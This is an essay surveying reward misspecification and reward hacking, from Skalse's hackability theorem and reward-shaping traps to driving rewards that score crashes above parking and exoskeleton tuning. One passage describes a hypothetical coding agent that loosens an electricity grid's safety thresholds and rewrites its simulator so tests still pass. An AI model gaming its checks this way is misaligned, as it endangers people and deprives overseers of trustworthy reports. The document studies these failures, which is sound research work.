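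"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because cleaning more of those two rooms never leaves fewer rooms clean overall. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values more. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the robot can safely treat them as equal. This stops being safe if the kitchen is worth 3, because the robot would still choose to clean the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over the kitchen alone.

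These cases are safe only because the robot has just eight policies, one for each set of rooms. If it can also act at random, they are no longer safe. The proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is an example. A robot that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, scores 0.6 both by the proxy and for the owner. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen scores 0.5 by the proxy but 1.5 for the owner. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although the second is better for the owner.

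Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the robot may use every random policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same expected reward. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, so policies with equal reward lie on flat surfaces. If the surfaces for the two rewards are tilted differently, the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This also holds among nearly optimal policies, because the same tilt appears there. If the robot is limited to a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

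The theorem doesn't cover the speed-correcting car, which has infinitely many states, but the car shows the same pattern. The designer's loss is lowest at k = 3 and the passenger's at k = 1. Both losses fall as k rises towards 1, and both rise as k increases beyond 3. Only between 1 and 3 does changing k reduce one loss and increase the other. If the car offered only the settings 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the designer could safely optimise it, because both losses rank those settings in the same order.

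Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition of hackability is strict, since it counts any disagreement, even over a policy that no training process would find. They remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. They call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings.

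*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse, by the true reward, than some base policy such as typical human driving. Whether the designer's k = 3 counts as reward hacking then depends on what the passenger had before. If her old car had k = 0.2, her loss was 2.6 times its minimum, and the new car reduces it to 1.67 times. If her old car had any k between 1/3 and 3, the new one makes her worse off. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) instead defines overoptimisation as the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true one. As the designer increases k, that stage begins at k = 1, whatever the passenger drove before.

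### When a reward mistakes means for ends

A machine rewarded only for reaching its goal tends to learn slowly, so designers often reward progress as well. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that even a small reward for progress can produce the worst possible behaviour.

The example has three states. The machine spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward. From there it can try to move to an intermediate state, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability p. The intermediate state gives a penalty of 1 per step, and the machine can stay there or move to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M and sends the machine back to the common state.

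When p = 0.01 and M = 100, the best policy always moves. An average round trip lasts 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. The worst policy reaches the intermediate state and stays there, losing 1 at every step. If the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of +1 instead of −1 to encourage progress, staying there earns 1 per step, while the round trip earns 101 in 102 steps, or 0.99 per step. The optimal controller therefore stays in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

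In the general theorem, the faulty reward mixes the true reward with each state's value, which is the future reward expected from that state. Marklund and colleagues show that however small the share β of value in the mixture, the optimal controller gets stuck if M is large enough and p is small enough. Their proof works when p is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For β = 0.1, that means a chance of less than one in thirty and a goal worth more than 900. These conditions are stricter than necessary. In the example above, a share of just over 2% is enough for the controller to get stuck.

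This result is consistent with the bound for losses that nearly agree, which limits regret per step to twice the largest error in the reward. The error here is 2, so the limit is 4, and the actual regret is 1.97. But the bound is useless, because the best and worst policies are only 1.97 apart. Though the error is small compared with the reward of 100 for reaching the goal, it is large compared with the average reward per step that any policy can earn.

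Learned rewards are prone to this mistake. People who compare two short clips of behaviour may favour the one that seems likely to lead to a good outcome, but the standard method treats their choice as evidence that the clip was good in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of single moves, the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. As an example, they cite a program trained on a learned reward to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

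The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect a similar problem wherever a highly rewarded state is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. Ordinary cruise control has neither feature, since the set speed is the goal and the car can hold it indefinitely. A rehabilitation exoskeleton could plausibly have both. If its designer rewarded every assisted step and the patient wanted to walk unaided, recovery would end the rewards. Marklund and colleagues describe the same problem for a hypothetical AI therapist that earns its reward from small successes during treatment and loses its patient once she is cured.

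A designer can reward progress without changing which policies are preferred, as a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues shows. The cross-product 2·x·u does this for the speed-correcting car. It rewards the car for reducing the error and penalises it by the same amount if the error grows back, so the car gains no net reward by going back and forth.

### The controller's power

A loss that is harmless in a weak controller can be dangerous in a strong one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a controller that knows its environment perfectly and chooses whatever outcome scores best by a fixed proxy. They calculate how much information about people's real preferences the proxy must contain to keep the result above a safety threshold. The minimum is a factor that grows with the difficulty of picking out a safe outcome, divided by the probability,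 averaged over the environments a controller might face, that it could bring about a particular outcome it aims at.

Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe and the controller must reach a safe one at least half the time. The first factor is then about 2.3 bits. If the controller could reach any outcome it aimed at, the minimum would also be about 2.3 bits. If each outcome were attainable only one time in a billion, the minimum would be about 2.3 billion bits, because the proxy would have to identify safe alternatives for very many contingencies.

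The calculation assumes that the controller cannot use the value of one outcome to infer the value of any other. This is false for a cruise control, because an error of 1.01 m/s is about as bad as an error of 1 m/s, and two weights describe all the outcomes that matter. The three researchers also consider the case in which similar outcomes are equally good, and argue that the minimum may stay very high because similar outcomes are often unattainable together. They are concerned with machines that have far more options than a cruise control. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid and earns its reward for few outages and good results in simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass.

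They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, a controller that optimises some proxy by the right, limited amount does better than one that knows nothing about the environment or people's preferences. Engineers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by keeping the new policy close to an old one, but it is hard to know when to stop. In the battery example, the right moment is x = 5. The designer's measure is x itself, which keeps improving until 10, so the designer would have to ask the driver whether she is cold to find the stopping point.

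## How large is the gap in cars and exoskeletons?

Regret is easy to calculate for an invented passenger because the researcher chooses her weights. A real passenger's weights are unknown, so researchers have measured the gap indirectly. For cars, they have mostly checked whether published rewards agree with judgements that nearly everyone shares, such as that a parked car is better than a crashed one. For exoskeletons, they have measured how much energy a device saves its wearers and compared the result with the settings the wearers like.

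### Rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reviewed 19 papers on cars that learn to drive by reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries out actions and gradually adopts those that earn more reward. The review first appeared in 2021, and the papers it covers are older. Knox and colleagues studied ten of them closely. Only one described its learning problem in full, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details. They ended up with nine reward functions they could use to score whole trips.

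They first compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives a car one point for every metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. A car that crashes after 5 km therefore finishes with about 5,000 points, while a parked car has none. In a 2019 reward by Jianyu Chen and colleagues, a car moving at 5 m/s gains about 5 points every tenth of a second and loses 10 for a collision, so a fifth of a second of driving makes up for a crash.

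Knox and colleagues then worked out how often a car could crash before each reward function would rank it below a parked one. Take a 10 km trip for which arriving scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and crashing halfway scores −50. If the car arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes, its expected score is

10·p − 50·(1 − p)

This equals the parked car's score of 0 when p = 5/6. That is the indifference point, the probability of success at which the gamble and the safe alternative score the same. The car then completes five trips for every crash. Five full trips and the first half of the sixth add up to 55 km, so a car that crashes once every 55 km scores the same as a parked car, and one that crashes once every 60 km scores better.

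A crash penalty of 50, with a reward of 10 for arriving, is tiny by the standards of real traffic. With the other numbers unchanged, a designer who wanted at most one crash per 500,000 km would have to raise the penalty to about 500,000.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far US drivers travel between police-reported collisions. Drivers aged 16 and 17 crash more often per kilometre than any other age group. Multiplying their crash rate by 37, a published estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more, gives a rough rate for drunk teenagers. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, which came from a project on driving through crowds, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as that and still count as acceptable.

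That reward deducts at least 500 points for hitting a pedestrian or an obstacle, and more at higher speeds. It also deducts a point for every second the car spends on the road, so the penalty for the gentlest collision is only as large as that for a delay of a little over eight minutes.

The comparison with people is rough. Drivers don't report every minor collision to the police, whereas a reward function usually penalizes any collision, and the figure for drunk teenagers is the product of two estimates. But these problems could hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

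A lenient reward does not necessarily produce a dangerous car. As long as arriving scores more than crashing, the car will avoid a crash if it can do so without giving up other reward. The leniency matters when driving safely means giving some up, for example when the car could save a minute by pulling out into a small gap.

Some researchers also have a practical reason for small penalties. A car that has just started to learn crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is large enough, it will learn not to drive at all, because that scores better than driving badly. It then never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start from a controller that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves.

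They also say they don't want to condemn the papers, which they call excellent in many respects. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply. All nine come from research prototypes, so the review is evidence of how researchers wrote rewards around 2020, not of what any manufacturer's cars optimised.

### Other faults in the same rewards

Knox and colleagues list eight things that a driving reward should probably account for, including the passenger's experience, fuel, wear on the vehicle and effects on people outside it. By their admittedly subjective reading, all ten of the rewards they studied closely leave out at least one. The most commonly included criteria were progress, time and collisions.

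Even progress is hard to measure well. Suppose a reward counts the fraction of the route that a taxi covers. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that takes half of them to the door and cancels the other trips in advance. A passenger left halfway may be further from anything useful than when she started, and Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi for their own commutes.

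Thirteen of the 19 papers also used reward shaping, which here means rewarding habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged. These habits can conflict with good driving, since a careful driver changes lanes to keep away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the cars missed the best line round the track partly because their reward favoured the centre.

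All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards used trial and error, adjusting the weights or criteria until the car drove acceptably. This may be why Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loopholes, such as a car that circles forever to collect points for progress. A designer who saw that would have changed the reward. But the rewards were adjusted to suit the roads and learning method in the test, and nobody knows how they will work with others.

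### What driving rewards count now

Newer work has corrected some of these faults. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers still gave reward design too little attention and often represented safety only by a penalty at the moment of impact. It describes a car blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait as long as necessary, but a car that loses points for every moment of delay may score higher by driving into the obstacle. Under Chen's 2019 weights, a stationary car loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second, so it loses as many points by waiting ten seconds as it would in a collision.

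Abouelazm and colleagues wrote a reward that penalises a car for risk but not for running out of time. The risk penalty grows as the car gets too close to other traffic, so the car loses points well before an impact. They scaled every criterion to between zero and one and gave larger weights to higher priorities. Progress and risk rank above keeping to the desired speed, and comfort comes last. At simulated intersections without traffic lights, cars trained on this reward had 21% fewer collisions on average than cars trained on earlier kinds of reward, and got further along their routes.

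By Knox's test, though, the terms for the end of the trip are still lenient. Arriving scores up to 1, a collision at half the car's top speed scores −0.75, and both carry the same weight. If a parked car scores 0, a car that has four such crashes for every three successful trips can score as well as a parked one on these terms alone. The full reward is harder to judge because the car also gains and loses points along the way, including for risk. The improvement in collisions is real either way, but it is relative to other research rewards, not human drivers.

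*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) reports that most driving rewards still combine their terms into a single number and so lose their order of priority. A large enough gain in speed can then outweigh a loss of safety. Having a language model write the reward does not solve this problem, because the result is still a single number.

Designers also still shape rewards. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has terms for progress, speed and how the trip ends, and one that penalises distance from the centre of the lane. A car that moves over to give a cyclist more room therefore loses points. The reward has no term for comfort.

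Other researchers do include comfort in the reward. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists papers that penalise braking and others that penalise jerk, meaning sudden changes in acceleration. It also lists penalties for near misses with pedestrians and for entering the oncoming lane. A designer could build a fairly complete reward from the terms it lists.

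But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) advises designers to include only the criteria they need. Too many terms make the weights harder to adjust, give the car conflicting signals, and can obscure the main task. This advice is hard to reconcile with Knox's complaint about missing criteria. Both are reasonable, because a passenger needs a car that can learn to drive and that takes her comfort into account. The designer has to decide which of the passenger's concerns to leave out, and those that make learning difficult may not be the ones that matter least to the passenger.

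The public figures cover less than the rewards do. Knox and colleagues describe how California's regulator had companies report how far their test cars drove per disengagement (when the automation switches off or a safety driver takes over). The regulator also collected collision reports. Each measure covers distance and one kind of unwanted event, but neither covers the passenger's comfort or the delay to other drivers. One can worsen while the other improves, since a nervous safety driver who takes over early will cause more disengagements and prevent more collisions.

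### Do passengers want a car to drive as they do?

A designer could copy the user's driving instead of writing a loss. If she brakes late and overtakes often, her automated car could do the same. Basu and colleagues tested this idea with a driving simulator in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2017). People generally preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did. They also tended to choose the style they believed was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively. Their preferences also depended on the traffic situation.

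A designer who infers a driver's weights from her driving could therefore build a car that the driver dislikes. In the example of the car that corrects its speed, someone who drives with k = 3 may want to be driven with k = 1.

One reason may be that a driver knows when she is about to brake and a passenger does not. Knox and colleagues point out that many people have felt afraid when a driver braked later than they would have liked. Until the braking starts, the passenger can't tell whether the driver has noticed the danger. The stop turns out to be safe, so a loss that counts only collisions and delay would not include the passenger's fear.

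Peng and colleagues (2022) compared three automated styles in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*. Two were recordings of human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive, and the third came from a machine-learning system. People found the human styles more comfortable and natural than the machine-learning one, and the defensive style the more comfortable of the two human styles, especially on difficult roads. People who enjoy taking risks were more likely to find the aggressive style natural. Passengers thus seem to want a car that drives like a person, though not necessarily like themselves. Both experiments used simulators, where there is no risk of injury or of being late, so people may want more or less caution on a real trip.

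A passenger may also want different things on different days. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a car whose passenger can ask for fast driving, comfortable driving or an emergency stop, with separate rewards for these requests. The reward for fast driving puts less weight on comfort, but its penalty for collisions outweighs everything else. The designers chose the numbers in this reward by "empirical fine-tuning", looking for a good balance between safety and traffic efficiency. The passenger can therefore choose between rewards, but the designers decide how much comfort she gives up when she asks to go fast.

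### Energy saved and settings preferred

Exoskeleton designers have a measurable criterion in metabolic cost, the energy that a person's body uses. Researchers estimate it from the oxygen she breathes in and the carbon dioxide she breathes out. *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* (Janwani, Lerner and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is the most common objective when researchers adjust a device to its wearer. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the goal as assistance that is both efficient and comfortable. Designers who minimise metabolic cost alone are hoping that comfort will follow.

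*Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans* (Young, Foss and colleagues, 2017) tested whether wearers prefer the settings that save them the most energy. Ten people walked on a treadmill in a hip exoskeleton driven by compressed air. Four settings helped with hip extension, which moves the thigh backwards, and four helped with flexion, which swings the thigh forwards. These settings also differed in when the push began during each stride. In a ninth setting, the device gave no help. After each change, wearers nodded to show whether they preferred the new setting to the previous one.

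Young and colleagues expected people to prefer the settings that required less metabolic energy, but they found no relation between preference and energy use (p = 0.752, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of one). Nine of the ten people preferred help with flexion, although help with extension tended to save more energy. When each kind of help had its best timing, six people used less energy with extension and four with flexion. At least five of the nine who preferred flexion therefore used less energy with extension.

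Both criteria did favor some assistance over none. People tended to prefer a powered setting to the unpowered device, and they usually used less metabolic energy in the powered settings.

Resolving the disagreement about flexion would also sacrifice little by the designer's own measure. With the best timing for each person, help with flexion reduced metabolic cost by 9.7% on average and help with extension reduced it by 10.3%, so a designer who gave everyone the help they liked would lose less than one percentage point. The user's regret is how much worse the wearers would feel if the designer insisted on extension. The experiment can't show this, because a nod shows which setting a person prefers but not how strongly.

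### Can wearers feel the saving?

Young's participants may have ignored the energy they saved because they could not feel it. Medrano, Thomas and Rouse measured how large a change in energy use has to be before people notice it (*Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?*, 2022). Ten people walked in powered ankle exoskeletons whose settings changed every two minutes. After each change, they showed with a thumb up or down whether they were working harder than before. Eight of them gave 100 answers each, over several days.

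On average, participants needed a 22.7% change in metabolic cost to answer correctly three times out of four. The best exoskeletons of the time reduced metabolic cost by about 14% compared with wearing no device. Medrano and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's answers. For someone with the average threshold, the curve predicts 66% correct answers for a 14% change and 56% for a 5% change, compared with 50% for guessing. Thresholds varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so some could probably feel savings that others missed.

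In Young's experiment, only one of the ten participants had two powered settings that differed by more than 22.7% in metabolic energy use. That threshold comes from a different device, but it makes the lack of a relation between preference and energy use less surprising. It doesn't explain why nine of the ten preferred flexion. People who felt no difference would have split more evenly, so the wearers must have noticed something other than the energy they saved.

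People may also benefit from an energy saving they don't notice. Medrano and colleagues cite experiments in which walkers adopted step widths and gaits that reduced the energy they used, apparently without noticing. Someone who walks all day might be less tired in the evening and never know why. But she would have little reason to buy the device, which was the researchers' main concern.

Medrano, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *The economic value of augmentative exoskeletons and their assistance*, tried to put a price on the whole experience of wearing an exoskeleton. Participants bid for the job of walking uphill for two minutes at a time. The lowest bidder had to walk and was paid the second-lowest bid, while the others rested. This format, called a Vickrey auction, gives people a reason to bid honestly, because a bidder who asks for too much may miss a payment she would have accepted,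 and one who asks for too little may have to walk for less than she wanted. If an exoskeleton makes the walk more pleasant, its wearer should be willing to walk for less money.

On average, the powered exoskeleton was worth 5.8% to the 16 participants, which is too little to distinguish from zero in a group of that size. Ten of them also walked with the device switched off. For them, wearing the unpowered device was worth −31.8%, and the assistance alone was worth 33.8%. The assistance therefore did little more than make up for the burden of wearing the device.

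Participants differed widely around the average. Some asked for much less money when they wore the powered device and others asked for more, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. This was probably not just random variation, because the prices of four people who repeated the walk without an exoskeleton varied by only about 3% between sessions. A metabolic measurement accounts for the weight a person carries, but not for noise or a strap that rubs. The bids reflect all of these, but we can't tell from them which mattered.

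### When wearers choose the settings

If wearers care about more than energy, a designer could let them adjust the device and then measure how much energy they use with the settings they choose. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, did this with 11 healthy people who had never worn an exoskeleton. Two motors at the hips pushed each thigh backwards and then forwards during every stride. With a thumbstick, the wearers could change the two moments in the stride when the push was strongest and the two when it changed direction, but not how strong the push was. They walked on a treadmill and kept adjusting the timing until they were satisfied.

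This took them 10.9 minutes on average, and half of them tried more than about 30 settings. With the settings they chose, they used 16.6% less energy than when the device gave no help, with individual savings ranging from 12.2% to 21.6%. That comparison overstates the device's benefit, because the wearers carried its weight both times. Schäfer and colleagues estimate a saving of 13.1% compared with walking without it, in the middle of the range for earlier hip exoskeletons.

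This may be consistent with Young's finding that preference is a poor guide to energy use. Schäfer and colleagues also moved each of the four points away from the wearer's choice, by up to 8% of a stride in either direction, and found no significant change in the energy saved. Energy use seems to vary little near its minimum, like the loss of the speed-correcting car near its best gain. People can then find this low-energy range by feel and choose a comfortable setting within it while using almost no extra energy. Within that range, their preferences would show no relation to energy use, as Young found.

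The settings people chose for the same point differed by up to 22.5% of a stride, but the average settings were close to those that earlier experiments had reached by minimising metabolic energy use. Two of the four averages were within about 1% of a stride of the results from two such experiments, one on each direction of push, and the other two differed by 5.5% and 7.2%. A third experiment had found somewhat different optimal timings, and the averages differed from those by up to 11.6%.

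Schäfer and colleagues believe the wearers were also trying to be comfortable, because earlier research suggests a push of this strength could save 20 to 25%. That is plausible, but inexperience could explain the shortfall just as well. In one earlier study, people kept improving for about 109 minutes of walking in an exoskeleton. Some of Schäfer's participants also tried only a small part of the available range, and nobody searched for the setting that saved each person the most energy. All 11 started from the same timings, which may already have saved some energy before they touched the thumbstick.

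On average, wearers felt less in control of their own movements when the device helped them, a drawback that neither energy nor tuning time measures. In a short questionnaire by Schäfer and colleagues, their sense of control averaged 0.80 out of 1 without help and 0.49 with the settings they had chosen for themselves. Only one person felt more in control with the help.

In September 2026, Janwani and colleagues compared energy use and comfort in the same people. Their exoskeleton estimated the effort of the wearer's own hip muscles and added a fraction of it. Each setting specified how strongly the exoskeleton helped in each of two directions and how long it delayed that help. Participants tried 24 settings for three minutes each and rated the comfort of each from 1 to 5 while the researchers measured their energy use. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate which settings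 were Pareto-optimal for each person's energy use and comfort.

There were only three participants, and they differed sharply. For one, strong help in both directions was comfortable and efficient, so minimising that person's metabolic energy use would also have made the device comfortable. For another, the most comfortable setting was with the exoskeleton switched off, while the most efficient had the help with flexion almost at its maximum. This person's Pareto-optimal settings ranged from one extreme to the other, and the best one would depend on the weight given to comfort. Late help was uncomfortable and inefficient for all three.

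To check the model, the researchers gave each person six new settings, three that it predicted to be Pareto-optimal and three that it predicted to be bad. The predicted Pareto-optimal settings did better in every case. The model also correctly ranked these three settings against each other for energy and comfort in 17 of 18 comparisons. The differences between participants are therefore unlikely to be just noise, although three people are too few to show how common each pattern is.

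Only one person found strong help comfortable, and that person was the only one who had worn the device before. The two newcomers were most comfortable with weak help. People in the pilot tests often changed their minds about comfort within a single trial, so the researchers let participants revise their ratings. If practice made strong help comfortable, a device that minimises a newcomer's discomfort on the first day may give her much less help than she would want a month later.

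## Can a user infer the designer's trade-offs from the controller's decisions?

People who buy a self-driving car usually can't adjust its trade-offs the way the exoskeleton wearers could with a thumbstick, so they have to judge those trade-offs by what the car does. Bontempi designed Ethics2vec to help them work out, from a controller's decisions, how much weight it gives to one kind of harm compared with another. The name follows Word2Vec, which turns words into lists of numbers so that similar words lie close together. Bontempi hopes to map controllers by their ethics in the same way.

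The method assumes that the designer chose the setting that minimizes some loss. At that setting, a tiny change in either direction leaves the loss unchanged, because otherwise the designer could have lowered it further. This is called the first-order condition. An observer who knows how a tiny change would affect each kind of harm can look for the weights on the harms that make those effects cancel out.

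### When should the car brake?

Suppose a car detects something on the road that may be a pedestrian or a plastic bag. It combines its sensor readings into a score, which tends to be higher for pedestrians, and brakes if the score reaches a threshold τ. Braking for a bag is a false alarm (false positive), with loss L_FP. Failing to brake for a pedestrian is a miss (false negative), with loss L_FN. P_P is the share of cases with a pedestrian, and P_N is the share without one.

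A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of pedestrians for whom the car brakes, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of bags for which it brakes. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve, short for receiver operating characteristic. The designer's average loss is

L(τ) = L_FP·P_N·FPR(τ) + L_FN·P_P·(1 − TPR(τ))

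At the best threshold the derivative of this loss is zero, so

L_FP·P_N·dFPR/dτ = L_FN·P_P·dTPR/dτ

If the designer lowers the threshold slightly, the left side measures the cost of the extra false alarms and the right side the benefit of the extra pedestrians noticed. Rearranging gives the slope of the ROC curve at the chosen threshold:

dTPR/dFPR = (L_FP/L_FN)·(P_N/P_P)

An observer who can measure the slope and knows how common pedestrians are can therefore calculate the ratio of the two losses.

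For example, suppose the scores for bags and pedestrians follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the car brakes for 93% of pedestrians and 31% of bags. The slope is the height of the pedestrian curve at 0.5 divided by the height of the bag curve there, or e^(−1.125)/e^(−0.125) = e^(−1), about 0.37. If there is a pedestrian in 1% of cases, P_N/P_P is 99 and L_FN/L_FP is 99·e, or about 269. The designer has therefore acted as if one miss were as bad as 269 needless stops, and the car brakes once the probability of a pedestrian reaches 1 in 270.

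### The same car in Naples

This rule quantifies Bontempi's example of the Arizona-trained car in Naples. Suppose a pedestrian is present in 1% of cases in Arizona and 10% in Naples. The car's sensors and threshold have not changed, so the slope is still e^(−1). But P_N/P_P has fallen to 9, so a miss now counts as only about 24 needless stops. The car keeps driving until the probability of a pedestrian reaches about 4%.

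| | Pedestrian present | Threshold | Bags braked for | Pedestrians missed | Needless stops equal to one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 1% | 0.5 | 31% | 6.7% | 269 |
| Naples, same threshold | 10% | 0.5 | 31% | 6.7% | 24 |
| Naples, same weights | 10% | −0.7 | 76% | 0.3% | 269 |

A designer who kept the Arizona weights would have to lower the threshold to −0.7 for Naples. The car would then miss very few pedestrians but brake for three bags out of four, which would probably make it unbearable in city traffic. Better sensors would ease this trade-off.

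Bontempi concludes that an Italian driver who accepts the car's style implicitly gives human life less weight than the American designers did. This depends on the acceptance premise, that anyone who accepts a controller shows that it is optimal for her own weighted criteria. The arithmetic supports a narrower conclusion, that the unchanged car behaves in Naples as if its designer had given a miss one-eleventh as much weight. An observer needs the share of pedestrians in Arizona to infer what the designer intended, and the share in Naples to infer what trade-off the car makes there.

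Medical tests have the same problem. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) examines a popular way of setting a test's threshold, which maximises the share of ill people who test positive plus the share of healthy people who test negative. This puts the threshold where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. A missed patient then counts as much as three false alarms if a quarter of the people tested are ill, but only a third as much as one false alarm if three-quarters are ill. Researchers who use this method as a neutral default make these trade-offs without choosing them. For example, because lung cancer is more common in men, the method implies that missing it matters less in a man than in a woman, a view Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist holding.

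A car company could make the same mistake. With the Arizona figures, the recipe would set the threshold at 1, which treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a needless stop. An observer could correctly infer that ratio, even though nobody at the company had ever weighed missing a pedestrian against stopping needlessly.

### A rule from the 1950s

The slope rule is much older than self-driving cars. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits it to *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954), which asked how an observer should decide whether a varying voltage contains a signal or only noise. That work became part of signal detection theory, which psychologists and doctors later applied to yes-or-no decisions. People normally use the theory to set a decision threshold based on how bad each kind of error is. Swets and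 colleagues complain that few people who make diagnoses know or use it, even when the stakes are high, as when checking aircraft wings for cracks.

Inferring trade-offs from a decision rule is not new either. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) calls this inverse decision theory and credits it to Swartz and colleagues and to Davies, who applied it to doctors choosing treatments after a few tests. For example, a radiologist who orders further examinations whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5% acts as if a missed cancer were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. With a threshold of 2%, the factor is 49. Bontempi mainly adds the map of controllers and the extension to continuous control.

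Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives a formula that shows why the share of pedestrians matters so much. If the two bell curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are a distance d apart, with the bag curve centred on 0, the best threshold is

τ = d/2 + (1/d)·[ln(P_N/P_P) + ln(L_FP/L_FN)]

For the car, d is 2, and the formula gives 1 + ½·(4.6 − 5.6) = 0.5. The frequencies and the losses affect the threshold only through their sum inside the brackets. A designer who expects pedestrians in 1% of cases and considers a miss as bad as 269 stops therefore chooses the same threshold as one who expects them in 10% of cases and considers a miss as bad as 24. Their cars would make identical decisions on every road, so a user could not tell the two designers apart by watching the cars.

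### What an observer has to see

Bontempi's user records what the car sensed, what it did and what it should have done. From this record she can calculate one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, which give a single point on the ROC curve. She can't find the curve's slope from one point. To trace the curve, she would need the car's internal scores, which a finished product is unlikely to display.

She can get round this by assuming that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width. The two rates then determine both the distance between the curves and the threshold, as Landy shows. In the example, 93% and 31% give a distance of 2, a threshold of 0.5 and a slope of e^(−1). If the widths differ, the two rates are not enough. Bontempi's formula for this case also needs correcting, because it leaves out a factor for the widths. If the pedestrian scores were twice as spread out as the bag scores,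 his formula would give twice the correct slope, and the user would think the designer minded a miss half as much as he did.

Misses are also rare. In Arizona, a car that detected something on the road 10,000 times would meet about 100 pedestrians and fail to brake for about seven of them. Even if the user knew the false-alarm rate exactly, she would infer a ratio of about 260 from seven misses, about 400 from four and about 215 from nine, and the same car could easily produce any of these counts. A more precise estimate would require many more misses, which no owner should try to collect on public roads, but a manufacturer or regulator could collect them in a simulator.

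Laidlaw and Russell found that an observer can infer a decision-maker's trade-offs more easily when the decisions are made under uncertainty. If a traveller has a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, nobody would quarantine her, so an observer learns nothing from the decision about how an official weighs freedom against public health. If she has symptoms and no test result, officials with different values will decide differently. The number of decisions an observer needs is inversely proportional to how often cases fall close to the threshold, and if every case is clear-cut, no number is enough. A car with perfect sensors would never miss a pedestrian or brake for a bag, so an observer could not infer how it weighs those two errors, and the weights would not affect this decision.

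The decision maker doesn't have to be fully optimal. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can still recover the exact ratio if, for example, a doctor ignores some test results but makes the best use of the others. This is easiest if the observer knows which results the doctor ignores, though under some conditions she doesn't need to know. But Laidlaw and Russell assume that she knows the true probabilities behind each case. For a driver, those probabilities would be about as hard to obtain as the car's scores.

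Bontempi tested the yes-or-no version on 20 simulated agents. He gave each a different ratio of losses, computed its optimal threshold, and estimated the ratio from the agent's behaviour on a test set. The estimates were close to the true ratios, which confirms that the calculation can be reversed when the agent minimises a loss of the assumed form. No people took part, and no agent had a badly chosen threshold or a designer with mistaken beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a commercial car.

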